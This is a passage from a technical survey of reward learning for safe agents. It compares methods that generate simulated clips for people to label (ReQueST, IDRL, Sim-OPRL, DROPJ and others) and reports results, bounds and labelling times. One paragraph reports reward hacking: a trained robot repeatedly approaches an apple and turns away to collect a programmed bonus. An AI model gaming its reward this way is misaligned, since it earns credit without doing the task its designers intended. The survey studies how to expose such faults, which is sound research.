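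*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Latent-Space Collocation* (Rybkin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured this difference for robot planning. Its method, LatCo, lets the plan break the simulator's rules early in the search, then raises the penalty for doing so until the plan is feasible. In one task, a robot has to push a thermos flask with a stick. In the early plans, the stick flies through the air by itself. This steers the search towards plans that put the stick near the thermos, and later steps of the search find a way for the arm to move it there. LatCo succeeded in 37% of trials, against 1% for the best shooting method. In a simpler reaching task, the figures were 91% and 20%.

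In both tasks, the robot received a reward only when it finished the job. On standard tasks that give rewards at almost every step, shooting was often as good or better. This suggests that free states help most when the interesting region is small and nothing along the way indicates where it is, as with a trap or a hole in the floor.

The comparison is imperfect because Rybkin and colleagues needed plans a robot could execute, whereas a ReQueST clip only has to be something a person can judge. With a fixed $\lambda$, the finished clip may still contain an impossible step. A fixed weight also takes some effort to set. When Rybkin and colleagues replaced their automatic tightening with a constant weight, success at pressing a button fell from 55% to 40%, and even reaching 40% took extensive tuning.

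### Keeping the clips comprehensible

With camera images, a search over individual pixels would find noise patterns that score highly because they make the reward networks disagree, but that show the person nothing to label. ReQueST avoids this in Car Racing by searching over the encoder's 32 numbers and using the decoder to turn them into pictures. Rybkin and colleagues explain that images of real scenes make up a tiny part of all possible images. When they tried collocation directly on images, success at pressing the button fell to 18%.

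Compression alone doesn't solve the problem, because the decoder can produce an image even from 32 numbers that no real scene would produce. The clips are easier to follow when the search must also stay consistent with the predicted motion. In the realistic versions on the project page, each clip shows a recognizable piece of driving. The versions tuned to be informative give more weight to the acquisition function. They mostly show similar behaviour but look less real. Only the novelty clip, in which the car goes into the void, shows different behaviour.

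Reddy and colleagues varied $\lambda$ to see which balance trained the best reward models, and DeepMind reports that the answer differed between domains. A plausible reason is that labels depend on realism more in some domains than in others. On the map, a state is little more than a position, and anyone who knows where the trap is can label a position regardless of how the robot got there. Requiring realism there doesn't improve the label and makes the trap harder to reach. In a video game, an unrealistic state may be a smear of grey and green with no correct label.

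The sweep probably underestimates the value of realism for human labellers, whom strange pictures might confuse, tire or annoy. The user in these experiments was a program that answered from a known reward function, so strange pictures didn't affect it in these ways. A project that uses human labellers would probably want a higher $\lambda$ than these results suggest, at least where the states are images.

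### Which of the four functions matter

Reddy and colleagues also ran an ablation study, removing acquisition functions to see how much worse the method became. According to DeepMind, the usefulness of each function depended on the domain and on how much training data had already been collected. The study therefore doesn't give a general ranking, and a team that can use all four has little reason to drop one in advance.

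The dependence on the amount of data fits how the functions work. Novelty needs no trained reward model, so it can be useful from the first round. Low predicted reward becomes a good guide to danger only after someone has labelled some dangerous examples. High predicted reward should matter most once the reward model is nearly good enough to deploy, because an agent would find and exploit the faults that remain.

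The domain also matters. The map was built around a trap far from the agent's starting point, which favours functions that reach distant places. In Car Racing, the grass is always a second or two away and nearly any clip can end up on it, so learning exactly where the road ends is harder than finding danger.

### Is choosing better than drawing clips at random?

The simplest alternative to these methods is to feed random actions into the same simulator and show people the resulting clips. How well this works depends on how often random behaviour reaches the states that matter. In the 3D arena of Rahtz and colleagues, only about 10 of 500 random clips showed the robot eating an apple. A reward model trained on simple good, neutral and unsafe labels for these clips had only those few examples of success to learn from, and the resulting agent could barely eat one apple per episode.

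ReQueST's lead over earlier methods combines the benefit of imagining clips with the benefit of selecting them, because the earlier methods took their clips from the training environment. In DeepMind's chart for Car Racing, ReQueST's agent peaks at a reward of nearly 1,700, while agents trained with the earlier methods stay below 1,000. Reddy and colleagues found no gain when the agent faced the same starting states in the test as in training. Imagined clips are most useful when the agent will face situations it wouldn't otherwise have met.

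Other studies show that a reasonable acquisition function can perform worse than random choice. In an experiment by Lindner and colleagues, simulated robots had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and a program rated short clips. The experiment measured *regret*, which is the total reward of the best possible policy minus that of the learned policy, so lower is better. The table gives the regret after 20 questions.

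| How the system chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| To reduce uncertainty about the reward everywhere | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To tell apart the policies that might be best | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions at random and choosing them to reduce uncertainty everywhere both spread the questions over the whole corridor, including parts that mattered little for improving the robot's policy. The successful method began with clips near the starting point and moved farther along as the robot learned to move. Ensemble disagreement is closer to reducing uncertainty everywhere, since it responds to uncertainty even in places a good policy would never go.

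Similar doubts have come up with language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random choice with a method that picks pairs of answers by the model's uncertainty and then by the gap between their predicted rewards, and found random choice to be a strong competitor. The paper suggests that a model with good pretraining may already supply varied and relevant candidates, which leaves less for selection to add. ReQueST's reward models had no such pretraining, so the result is more relevant to future versions built on large pretrained networks than to the original experiments.

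### Scores closer to the value of information

Information directed reward learning (IDRL), the method that did well in the corridor, comes closer to the ideal criterion than ReQueST's four functions do. It keeps a set of policies that could each be optimal given the labels so far, and picks the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. It then selects the query whose answer should reveal the most about that difference.

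Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot can make only four moves. Both of the routes that might be best pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

The full method needs fewer labels but more computing time. In the corridor tasks it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods, because it had to keep finding new candidate policies. On eight standard robot tasks with neural-network reward models, it was better on average but did worse than random choice on a few.

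A more serious obstacle to using IDRL for safety is that it assumes a single environment. Lindner and colleagues warn that it might not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalizes. On the map with the trap, every good route from the agent's usual starting corner leads directly to the nearby goal. IDRL would therefore place almost no value on learning about the trap, and the reward model would lack information about it when the agent later started on the other side. Lindner and colleagues propose looking for policies that do well across a range of environments, which would make the trap relevant again if the range included starting points near it.

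*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) offers a compromise. Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the method selects only the questions needed to identify a group of equivalent reward functions. The designer decides what counts as equivalent, such as ranking all behaviours in the same order. The approach beat ordinary information gain in three settings, including an assistive robot whose learned reward had to carry over to a different domain. A designer concerned about safety could presumably count two reward functions as equivalent only if they identify the same unsafe states, though the paper's own examples concern rankings and choices.

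### The two-round scheme of 2022

Rahtz and colleagues used a much simpler procedure for their 3D arena. They dropped disagreement and novelty, and replaced the open-ended loop with two rounds.

In the first round, the simulator started from frames in held-out human recordings and followed random sequences of actions. This produced 500 clips, and a contractor drew a curve for each to show how well the robot was doing in each frame. The researchers trained a first reward model on these curves. In the second round, they used this model to create 200 more clips, 100 designed to have high predicted reward and 100 to have low, and then trained an improved model on all the data.

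To compose a clip, the software calculates how the predicted reward depends on each pixel of the imagined frames, traces this back through the simulator to the actions, and adjusts the actions by gradient descent. This is a shooting method because the states always follow the simulator, so there is no $\lambda$ to set.

The scheme makes up for the missing novelty function through the frames its clips start from. A 50-step clip lasts less than a second, so it can't take the robot far. But the starting frames come from recordings by contractors who had instructions to visit every part of the arena, including the edges. The contractors therefore did much of the exploring that the novelty function does in the original method. Dropping that function would be riskier if the recordings covered the environment less thoroughly.

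The high-reward clips can also miss faults that lie outside the reward model. The researchers programmed a bonus for eating an apple into the agent's reward, triggered when the predicted reward rose above a threshold and then suddenly dropped. The deployed robot sometimes collected the bonus by approaching an apple and turning sharply away, then looking back and doing it again. The clip search used only the reward model's predictions, without the bonus, so it did not favour clips of this behaviour that a person could correct. To expose reward hacking, the search has to maximize the same total reward as the agent, including any bonuses.

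Rahtz and colleagues also mention that neither random actions nor extreme predictions produce the mix of states that a deployed agent meets. They think this is partly why a reward model's error on held-out curves predicted the agent's performance poorly.

They didn't test whether the 200 composed clips improved the reward model more than another 200 random ones would have. When they trained reward models on different fractions of the combined set, performance levelled off at about 250 clips. Each fraction mixed both kinds, so this doesn't show how much the second round contributed. It does suggest that the contractor could have judged fewer than half as many clips with little loss in performance, if the smaller set had a similar mix.

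## Other ways to produce the clips

ReQueST's gradient search is slow, and the person has to wait for it in every round. Later methods get their clips from plans that a planner has already considered, from policies trained inside the simulator, or from a person driving in it. The choice affects how much work it takes to produce the clips and which dangers people see.

### Plans the planner rejected

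A robot that plans in a learned simulator generates many hypothetical trajectories and discards nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues' method, MoP-RL (model-based preference-based reinforcement learning), saves some for people to compare.

Their planner uses the *cross-entropy method*, which searches for a good action sequence by repeated sampling. It draws a batch of sequences from a broad probability distribution, runs each through the dynamics model, and scores the results with the current reward model plus a bonus for unfamiliar states. It then refits the distribution to the few best sequences and draws the next batch from the refitted distribution. After several rounds the sequences are similar. The robot carries out the first action of the average sequence, and the planner starts again.

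For the robot on the platform, the first batch of plans would head in every direction, including over the edge, while the last would contain slightly different routes to the same apple. People would struggle to choose between two of those routes, so the software saves some of the best plans from the last round and some rejected ones from each earlier round. It does this at one random moment in each episode, so the starting state varies.

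The software then shows the person the pairs with the highest expected information gain. With an ensemble of reward networks, expected information gain is algebraically the same as ReQueST's disagreement score, applied to a comparison of two clips instead of the label for one step.

The experiments compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, which has no dynamics model. Both methods needed only 60 comparisons in the simple maze. In a version where the agent saw only images, each method had 1,000 comparisons. MoP-RL reached the goal in 25% of test runs after 2,000 exploratory runs and 800 practice runs, while PEBBLE never reached it, even after 5,000 exploratory runs and 3,300 practice runs. On the itch-scratching task, with 80 comparisons each, MoP-RL averaged a reward of −26.9 after 8 practice runs, and PEBBLE averaged −46.1 after 100. However, MoP-RL had first used 2,500 exploratory runs to build its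 simulator, while PEBBLE had used only 150 exploratory runs.

Ten imperfect demonstrations raised success in the image maze from 25% to 69%. The software trained a policy to imitate them, ran it in the simulator with varying amounts of random noise, and ranked the noisier runs as worse without asking a person to judge them. Doing this on a real robot would mean deliberately making it behave erratically.

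A program supplied all the comparisons and made no mistakes. Because PEBBLE has no simulator, the results don't show how much the saved plans contributed and how much came from planning in a simulator.

For safety, the bigger problem is that MoP-RL's robot keeps acting in the real environment while its reward model is only partly trained, which gives up ReQueST's main advantage. A project could run the planner entirely inside the simulator, but then it would lose the benefit that Liu and colleagues describe, which is getting the clips as a by-product, without extra planning. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, the DROPJ paper, counts the planning as significant extra computation, but it is extra only if the planner would not be running anyway.

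### Policies trained inside the simulator

When a project has a fixed set of recordings and no access to the environment until deployment, the simplest source of clips is the recordings themselves. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) calls this approach OPRL. It shows people pairs of recorded clips on which an ensemble of reward networks disagrees and asks which clip they prefer. It then fits a reward model to their answers and trains a policy on the same recordings.

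In one test, a ball had to reach a goal in a maze while avoiding a marked region, and it learned the detour from 25 comparisons. In a small study, six people taught a goal location in the same maze. The resulting policy scored 122.6, against 134.6 for one trained with the true reward function. But the marked region in the first test was harmless, and the recordings showed the ball travelling between random points, so it could pass through the region freely. If the region had been a pit, every clip of the ball entering it would have recorded an accident.

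Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the recorded clips with simulated ones. Their method, Sim-OPRL, trains five dynamics models and five reward models, each on a different sample of the data. For each reward model $\hat R_i$, it trains a policy inside the simulator to maximize

$$\hat R_i(s,a) - \lambda_T\, u_T(s,a)$$

where $u_T$ is the largest disagreement between the dynamics models about what happens next, and $\lambda_T$ sets how heavily it counts. Each policy is a candidate for the best one, given what the person has said so far. The software runs all the candidates in the simulator and selects two trajectories from different policies whose ranking the reward models dispute most. The person says which is better, the reward models learn from the answer, and the cycle repeats.

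The method is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about the simulator, because a person can resolve only the uncertainty about rewards. Showing someone a route may settle a disagreement between reward models about whether it is good, but not one between dynamics models about where it leads. In the second case, the person may also be judging events that could never happen. Once the questions stop, doubts about rewards can't be resolved either, so the final policy maximizes the average predicted reward minus penalties for both kinds of disagreement.

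Pace and colleagues prove a bound on how far this policy can fall short of the best possible one. Without constants and logarithmic factors, it has the form

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} \;\lesssim\; \frac{H R_{\max}\, C_T}{\sqrt{N_o}} + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{N_p}}$$

Here $V^{\pi^*}$ and $V^{\hat\pi}$ are the expected total rewards of the best policy and the learned one, $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The first term comes from errors in the simulator and shrinks with the number of recorded steps, $N_o$. It grows with $C_T$, which measures how poorly the recordings cover what the best policy would do. The second term comes from errors in the reward model and shrinks with the number of comparisons, $N_p$. The constant $\kappa$ depends on how the person's answers relate to the rewards.

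The second term of the corresponding bound for OPRL has an extra factor that measures how poorly the stored trajectories cover the best policy's trajectories. This factor can be very large. Sim-OPRL avoids it by asking about policies that might be the best.

The bound also implies that a worse simulator requires more human judgements. Suppose a project wants to come within 20 points of the best policy. If simulator errors account for 10 points, reward model errors can account for the other 10. If simulator errors account for 15, only 5 remain for the reward model. The second term shrinks with the square root of $N_p$, so the person then has to answer four times as many questions.

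The guarantee covers total reward, so it doesn't limit the number of accidents unless the reward function penalizes them heavily. It also assumes well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, which the practical version only approximates with ensembles and hand-set penalties.

Pace and colleagues counted the comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale:

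| Task | OPRL, random pairs | OPRL, most disputed pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem with five states | 32 | 30 | 4 |
| Grid with obstacles | 105 | 66 | 49 |
| Maze of four rooms | 92 | 53 | 41 |
| Simulated running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 |

The toy problem shows why stored clips can be uninformative. Comparing the recorded trajectories reveals little about how bad the one bad state is because they all include it, whereas a simulated trajectory can leave it out.

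The sepsis task is closer to a real use. A patient's state combines heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen, blood sugar and whether the patient has diabetes, which gives 1,440 possibilities. At each step the policy decides whether to give antibiotics, a blood-pressure drug and mechanical ventilation. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if three or more vital signs become abnormal, which counts as death. The simulator was trained on 10,000 recorded episodes in which a nearly optimal policy made some random choices. A method that could try treatments in the true environment needed 75 comparisons, a third as many as the method that avoided such experiments.

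A program answered from the true reward function, and no clinicians took part. Pace and colleagues suggest that hospitals might prefer to show experts synthetic patients because this keeps real records private. It is an open question whether doctors could judge the synthetic histories as reliably as the program did.

Shin and colleagues give another reason to be careful with such tests. They found that setting every recorded reward to zero hardly affected the final policy on many standard benchmarks, because the training algorithms largely imitate the recordings. The rewards did make a difference for the running robot, whose recordings came from random movement, but the difference barely passed the threshold Shin and colleagues had set.

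Sim-OPRL's penalty affects which dangers its clips can show. If a reward model wrongly favours the platform's edge and the recordings cover the edge well, one candidate policy will drive there and a person can correct the error. If the recordings say little about the edge, the penalty keeps both the clips and the final policy away from it. This protects the robot reasonably well as long as it starts in the usual places. On ReQueST's map, where the agent later started near a trap, Sim-OPRL would probably have the same problem as information directed reward learning, since nothing would lead its candidate policies near the trap.

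### A person at the controls

In DROPJ, a person searches for informative behaviour. The screen shows the simulator's current picture, the person presses an arrow key, and the dynamics model predicts what happens next. The person explores freely and also drives onto the grass on purpose. The paper calls this *one-shot* because the person makes all the material in one session before any labelling starts. In Car Racing, ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough. With potholes and other cars on the road, the researchers used 60 drives.

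The software then cuts clips from these drives at random. The researchers briefly tried other ways of selecting clips and saw no significant advantage. Random selection may be enough because drivers who are given five minutes to find interesting situations will probably spend most of that time looking for them.

DROPJ collects comparisons with reasons attached. The DROPJ paper also tested a variant called DROS to isolate the effect of where the clips came from. In DROS, the user labels steps as good, unsafe or neutral, as in ReQueST. Both methods used the same learned simulator and real human labels.

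ReQueST took 3 minutes 13.58 seconds to compose one 50-step clip. The model the paper treats as its best needed 75 clips, which took about 242 minutes to compute and some 102 minutes to label. DROS needed 5 minutes of driving and 61 minutes of labelling. According to a footnote, a ReQueST model trained on 45 clips also had the highest return. Using 45 clips would cut the computing to 145 minutes, still 29 times as long as the driving.

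These times depend on the hardware and on how the work is scheduled. In a two-round scheme like that of Rahtz and colleagues, the labeller is free while the computer composes the clips, so this step still uses computing resources but takes up less of people's time.

The driven clips also contained more varied states. The researchers slid a window along the states in each clip and calculated a determinant that is near zero when the states in the window are nearly the same and larger when they differ. The average score was 25.64 for DROS and 14.38 for ReQueST. A clip of a car standing still scores low, and one of a car swerving through bends scores high. The score doesn't measure variety between clips, so a set of almost identical swerving clips would also score high.

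To compare the variety of the clips, the researchers plotted all the states on a two-dimensional map. The states from DROS spread across most of it, while those from ReQueST formed tighter clusters. A few regions contained only ReQueST's states. The paper suggests that these are probably rare situations the agent doesn't need to prioritize. This is a weak argument in work on safety, where rare situations cause much of the trouble, though it may be true for winning a car race. The paper doesn't report what the clips from those regions showed.

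The evidence that driven clips produce a better agent is weaker than the evidence on cost. DROS had a higher average return than ReQueST at every number of labels tested. But a one-sided test comparing the best model from each method over ten trials gave p = 0.0605, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double that figure. The methods showed no difference in how long the car spent on the grass (p = 1.0).

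Testing one model from each method also doesn't measure the variation between drivers. A driver who crashes the same way throughout the session would produce a worse reward model, and ten more trials of one good model can't show how often that happens.

### Language models and redesigned scenes

Some recent methods use a language model to help produce the clips. *PRIMT* (2025) has the model write programs that generate trajectories, which gives more physically plausible results than asking it for the numbers directly. It also makes *counterfactual* clips by taking a trajectory that won a comparison and changing as few steps as possible to make it worse. On the platform, the two clips might match until the robot brakes in one and not in the other. Since everything else is the same, the reward model can learn that failing to brake made the second clip worse.

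In PRIMT, a language model also checks that the edited clip is worse. This saves human time, but it makes the method unsuitable for dangers that the language model doesn't recognize. A project could still ask people to compare such pairs.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) presents EARS, which collects preferences over imagined trajectories without sampling from the environment. A language model first designs features that the reward could depend on, and EARS then samples trajectories in terms of those features. Sampling raw observations instead worked substantially worse. In these tests, programs using the true reward function supplied the preferences, so the tests don't show whether people would find the trajectories easy to judge.

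*CRED* (2026) changes the scene as well as the behaviour, because the same pair of trajectories can be more informative in one environment than in another. For example, if there is a wall along a platform's edge, a person's choice between two routes that differ only in how close they pass to the edge reveals little about their tolerance for risk. Without the wall, the same comparison becomes useful. Changing the scene could help when the recordings show a hazard only in places where it doesn't matter.

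### Choosing a method

The DROPJ paper argues that gradient search becomes harder as actions gain dimensions, while the one-shot technique doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. That is true of the computation, but extra dimensions still make driving harder for a person. Arrow keys are enough for a car's steering, accelerator and brake, but a robot arm needs something like hand tracking, which the paper proposes but has not tested. If nobody can steer a machine by hand, a project has to use one of the automatic methods.

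Long clips are easier to produce by having a person drive in the simulator or by running a trained policy than by gradient search. A gradient search over a 50-step Car Racing clip has to adjust about 1,750 numbers, 32 for each state and three for each action, and every added step increases the total. A person can drive 1,000 steps in half a minute. Long clips are useful for showing dangers that develop slowly, such as a robot travelling too far to return on its battery, if the simulator stays accurate for that long and renders images fast enough for a person to drive.

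Having people control the simulator works best when they already know the dangers. Anyone can think of steering a car onto the grass, but in the sepsis simulation, a blood-pressure drug can also raise a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and a person inventing treatment plans may not think to try the drug on a diabetic patient. Searching for clips on which the reward models disagree could find this case without anyone thinking of it first, as long as the recordings contain enough diabetic patients for the simulator to have learned the effect.

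The one-shot technique also gives the person no way to look for the reward model's mistakes, because they drive before the model exists. DROPJ's labellers were supposed to prefer clips in which the car took a difficult bend. A reward model trained on such answers might learn to reward sharp steering on any road, and if the driver never swerved on a straight one, the driver's clips might contain nothing to contradict it. A search for the highest predicted reward would produce a clip of the car swerving on a straight road, as would the last rounds of MoP-RL's planner or a policy that Sim-OPRL trained on the faulty reward model.

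The DROPJ paper suggests training a reward model on driven clips and then running one or a few rounds of ReQueST's search to cover what the driver missed. The researchers didn't test this combination, but it looks like the best default for a system that a person can steer. At the speed they measured, ten optimized clips would add about 32 minutes of computing.

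## Collecting judgements and fitting the reward model

A person judges the clips, and a neural network learns to predict the judgements. Researchers have used four kinds of judgement with simulated clips. These kinds differ in how long they take and in how they convey that an accident is worse than slow progress.

| Judgement | What the person does | What training minimizes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
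| Class per step | Marks each step good, neutral or unsafe | Cross-entropy between predicted and chosen class | 1.7 s per step, or about 80 s for a 50-step clip |
| Reward sketch | Draws a curve under the clip | Squared error between predicted and drawn reward | 60 to 90 s for a 50-frame clip |
| Preference | Picks the better of two clips | Cross-entropy between predicted and actual choice | 7.1 s for a pair of 20-step clips |
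| Preference with a safety reason | Says whether each clip is safe, then picks the better one if both are | The same, with targets that depend on the reason | 7.9 s for a pair of 20-step clips |

The sketching times come from Rahtz and colleagues, who report about 90 seconds per sketch but also 500 sketches in eight hours, which works out at 58 seconds each. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, the DROPJ paper, measured the other times on Car Racing.

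### A class for each step

Reddy and colleagues chose classes partly because people can assign them easily. Training adjusts each network in the ensemble to make the classes a person assigned as probable as possible.

The designer decides how bad an unsafe step is by fixing a reward for each class, since the label only identifies the step as unsafe. The values given earlier for good, neutral and unsafe steps (1, 0 and −10) were for the map with the trap. In Car Racing, Reddy and colleagues used 10, 0 and −1 so that the car wouldn't drive too cautiously. If the networks give a step a 10% chance of being good and a 90% chance of being unsafe, its predicted reward is −8.9 with the map's values and +0.1 with Car Racing's. The same labels can therefore produce an agent that avoids the step or one that takes it, depending on the values chosen.

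Some classes are also hard to recognize in a simulated picture. In Car Racing, a good step takes the car onto a new patch of track, but the simulator doesn't draw the patches clearly. In the DROPJ experiments, the labeller had to infer progress from clues such as the accelerator setting and whether the next bend was getting closer. Reddy and colleagues avoided this difficulty by having a program supply the labels.

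### Drawing a curve

Reward sketching comes from work on robot arms that stack blocks and plug in USB keys. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people move a cursor along a video and draw a curve of the robot's progress. One person could label hundreds of frames per minute this way.

Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors detailed rules for the height of the curve. On a scale from −10 to 10, the curve was to be at 0 when no apple was visible, 2.5 for a distant apple and 10 for one very close. As soon as the robot came too close to the edge or a red block, the curve had to drop straight to −10, even if an apple was nearby. The contractors were not to use values between 0 and −10. The reward model then learned to predict the height from a single simulated image, with heights rescaled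 to run from −1 to 1.

The rules were necessary because squared error treats the exact height as meaningful. Cabi and colleagues had found that people agreed about which moments in a video were better but often used different overall scales. Their own loss therefore relies mainly on order. If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at frame $x_q$ than at frame $x_t$ of the same video, the loss for that pair is

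$$\max\{0,\; 0.1 - (\hat r(x_q) - \hat r(x_t))\}$$

The first term falls to zero once the better frame scores at least 0.1 higher. A second term pushes the scores of successful frames above 0.9 and those of other frames below 0.7.

Learning only the order of frames within a video would be risky for safety. If the robot stands at the edge for a whole clip, no frame is better than another, so the ranking term provides no training signal. With squared error, every frame in that clip has a target of −1. The drawback is that sketches are inconsistent with one another. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this mostly to the difficulty of judging distances, which the simulator's blurry pictures made worse.

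Cabi and colleagues say that sketching works when people can reliably compare two moments, but that it would be hard to use for tasks where variable speed matters or the movement is cyclic, as in walking.

### Why sketches did better than classes in the 3D arena

The agent that Rahtz and colleagues trained on good, neutral and unsafe labels had only about 10 apple-eating clips in 500 to learn from. It barely managed one apple per episode, about the same as an agent moving at random. The agent trained on sketches averaged two of the three apples.

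In this test, a good step was one in which the robot ate an apple. Eating is visible only because the apple disappears, so the reward model had to see five frames at a time to detect it. A sketch, by contrast, rises whenever the robot approaches an apple, so the model can learn which direction is better even from a clip in which the robot never reaches one. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that sparse labels also hindered the search for informative clips, because slightly changing the actions rarely changes the predicted reward. They could not check this because their label-trained models were too poor.

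The result points to a problem with rare successes more than with classes themselves. In Car Racing, a car that follows the road keeps reaching new patches, so good steps are common. In the arena, the researchers could have defined "good" as moving towards an apple, which would have produced many more positive examples. The comparison also slightly favours sketches because the agent trained on them received a programmed bonus for eating apples.

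### Making rare frames count

Even with sketches, most frames show neither an apple nor a hazard up close. A network trained on frames in their natural proportions could get a low average error by predicting a middling score for every frame. Rahtz and colleagues therefore sort the frames into three groups by their drawn values and fill each training batch of 64 with a fixed proportion from each group.

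| Situation | Drawn value | Share of each batch |
|---|---|---|
| Close to an apple | 0.7 to 1 | 40% |
| Close to a hazard | −1 to −0.5 | 30% |
| Neither | −0.5 to 0.7 | 30% |

If 2% of frames show an apple up close, each of those frames appears 20 times as often as it would in a random batch. The researchers also split each group separately into training and test data, because otherwise all the rare frames might have ended up in just one of the two.

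Balancing the batches also changes the model's predictions for ambiguous pictures. Suppose 5% of frames are close to a hazard, 93% are in the "neither" group, and one kind of blurry image shows a nearby edge one time in ten. If the other nine have a drawn value of 0, the prediction that minimizes squared error is −0.1. With balanced batches it is about −0.67, because hazard frames appear more than six times as often and ordinary ones about a third as often. This makes the robot more cautious near possible edges, but it also inflates the scores of blurry shapes that might be apples.

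The plateau came at about 250 sketches, or roughly four hours of work at the first round's pace. Rahtz and colleagues measured it in apples eaten, so it doesn't show whether more sketches would have reduced falls. They suspect that poor simulated pictures caused most of the reward model's mistakes. If so, the plateau reflects the simulator's quality, and a project with a better simulator might benefit from more sketches.

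### From preferences to rewards

A preference between two clips doesn't give either of them a score, so training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. The network predicts a reward for every step, and the rewards add up to a predicted return for each clip, $R_1$ and $R_2$. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

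$$p = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

If the returns are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. Training compares $p$ with a target $\mu$, which is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called it a tie. It minimizes the cross-entropy

$$-\mu \ln p - (1-\mu)\ln(1-p)$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between the returns, so adding 5 to the reward of every step would not change any prediction. The scores therefore have no natural zero. A planner can use them to rank plans, but not to detect that every available plan is unsafe.

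The DROPJ paper compared preferences with class labels, using the same simulator and clips of human driving. After 20 minutes of human feedback in each case, every version that used preferences earned a considerably higher return than class labels did. One likely reason is that neighbouring steps usually have the same label, so many of a clip's 49 labels add little information.

Plain preferences had no obvious effect on how much time the car spent on the grass. The paper's explanation is that neither preferences nor class labels has an explicit mechanism for safety requirements. This is only partly right for class labels, because the designer can make the penalty for unsafe steps as large as necessary. The experiments used Reddy and colleagues' constants for Car Racing, where one new patch of road makes up for ten steps on the grass. How safely the label-trained cars drove therefore depended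 on those constants as well as on the type of judgement.

### Adding a safety reason

A single choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that the reward model can then fit the choice using any feature that happens to correlate with it. A person who rejects a clip in which the car speeds onto the grass may be objecting to the speed or to the grass.

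DROPJ asks whether each clip is safe, and asks for a preference only if both are. The answers determine the target:

| First clip safe? | Second clip safe? | Preferred clip | Target $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not asked | 1 |
| No | Yes | Not asked | 0 |
| No | No | Not asked | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | First | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Second | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0.5 |

How the targets affect training depends on the gap between the predicted returns, $R_1 - R_2$. The derivative of the loss with respect to this gap is $p-\mu$, and the larger its magnitude, the harder training pushes the returns apart or together.

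| Gap | Prediction $p$ | Push with target 0.75 | Push with target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 apart | 0.50 apart |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 apart | 0.27 apart |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | None | 0.25 apart |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.20 together | 0.05 apart |

When both clips are safe, training stops widening the gap at $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, and shrinks any larger gap. When only the first is safe, training keeps widening the gap, though more weakly as the gap grows.

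The target for two unsafe clips is more questionable. A clip in which the car brushes the grass counts as equal to one in which the car drives far onto it, and the target of 0.5 pushes their returns together. A planner that can't avoid the grass altogether therefore gets little help in choosing the least bad option.

### Does the weighting guarantee safety?

The DROPJ paper presents a theorem that reward models trained with safety reasons prioritize safe behaviour over other objectives. The theorem assumes $w_s > w_{def} > 0.5$, where $w_s$ is the target for a safety-based choice and $w_{def}$ is the target for any other choice. According to the proof, a target further from 0.5 produces a larger gradient when the model is uncertain, so training pushes the model harder to fit safety-based choices.

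Near $p = 0.5$, the push is indeed twice as strong for a target of 1 as for 0.75, but once $p$ exceeds 0.875 it is stronger for 0.75. A better argument for a target of 1 is that it sets no limit on the final gap, so unsafe clips can end up scoring far worse than merely slow ones, whereas a target of 0.75 limits the gap to 1.10.

Neither argument guarantees how the deployed planner will behave. The planner adds up predicted rewards over a whole plan, so several high-reward steps may outweigh a short stretch on the grass. The simulator may also fail to predict that the car will leave the road.

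The conference version of the work shows how much the exact weights matter. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, in *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, trained models with 16 combinations of weights on 500 preference queries each. Three of them illustrate the problem:

| $w_{def}$ | $w_s$ | Mean return | Steps on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 2,097 | 0.0% |
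| 1 | 1 | 2,423 | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 1,332 | 11.7% |

The last combination satisfies the theorem's condition, yet the car spent nearly twice as much time on the grass as it did with equal weights of 1, which amount to plain preferences. Six of the 16 combinations satisfy the condition. In the three of these with $w_s = 1$, the car spent at most 1.1% of its steps on the grass, compared with 11.7% to 21.4% in the other three.

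The limit on the gap probably explains much of this. With $w_s = 0.9$, training stops widening the gap once a safe clip scores $\ln 9$, or about 2.20, above an unsafe one. These results show that ranking safety above performance in the labels isn't enough to make the car safer. They don't contradict the theorem's narrow claim about gradients, since a car that drives badly in general will also leave the road more often.

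### What the reasons achieved

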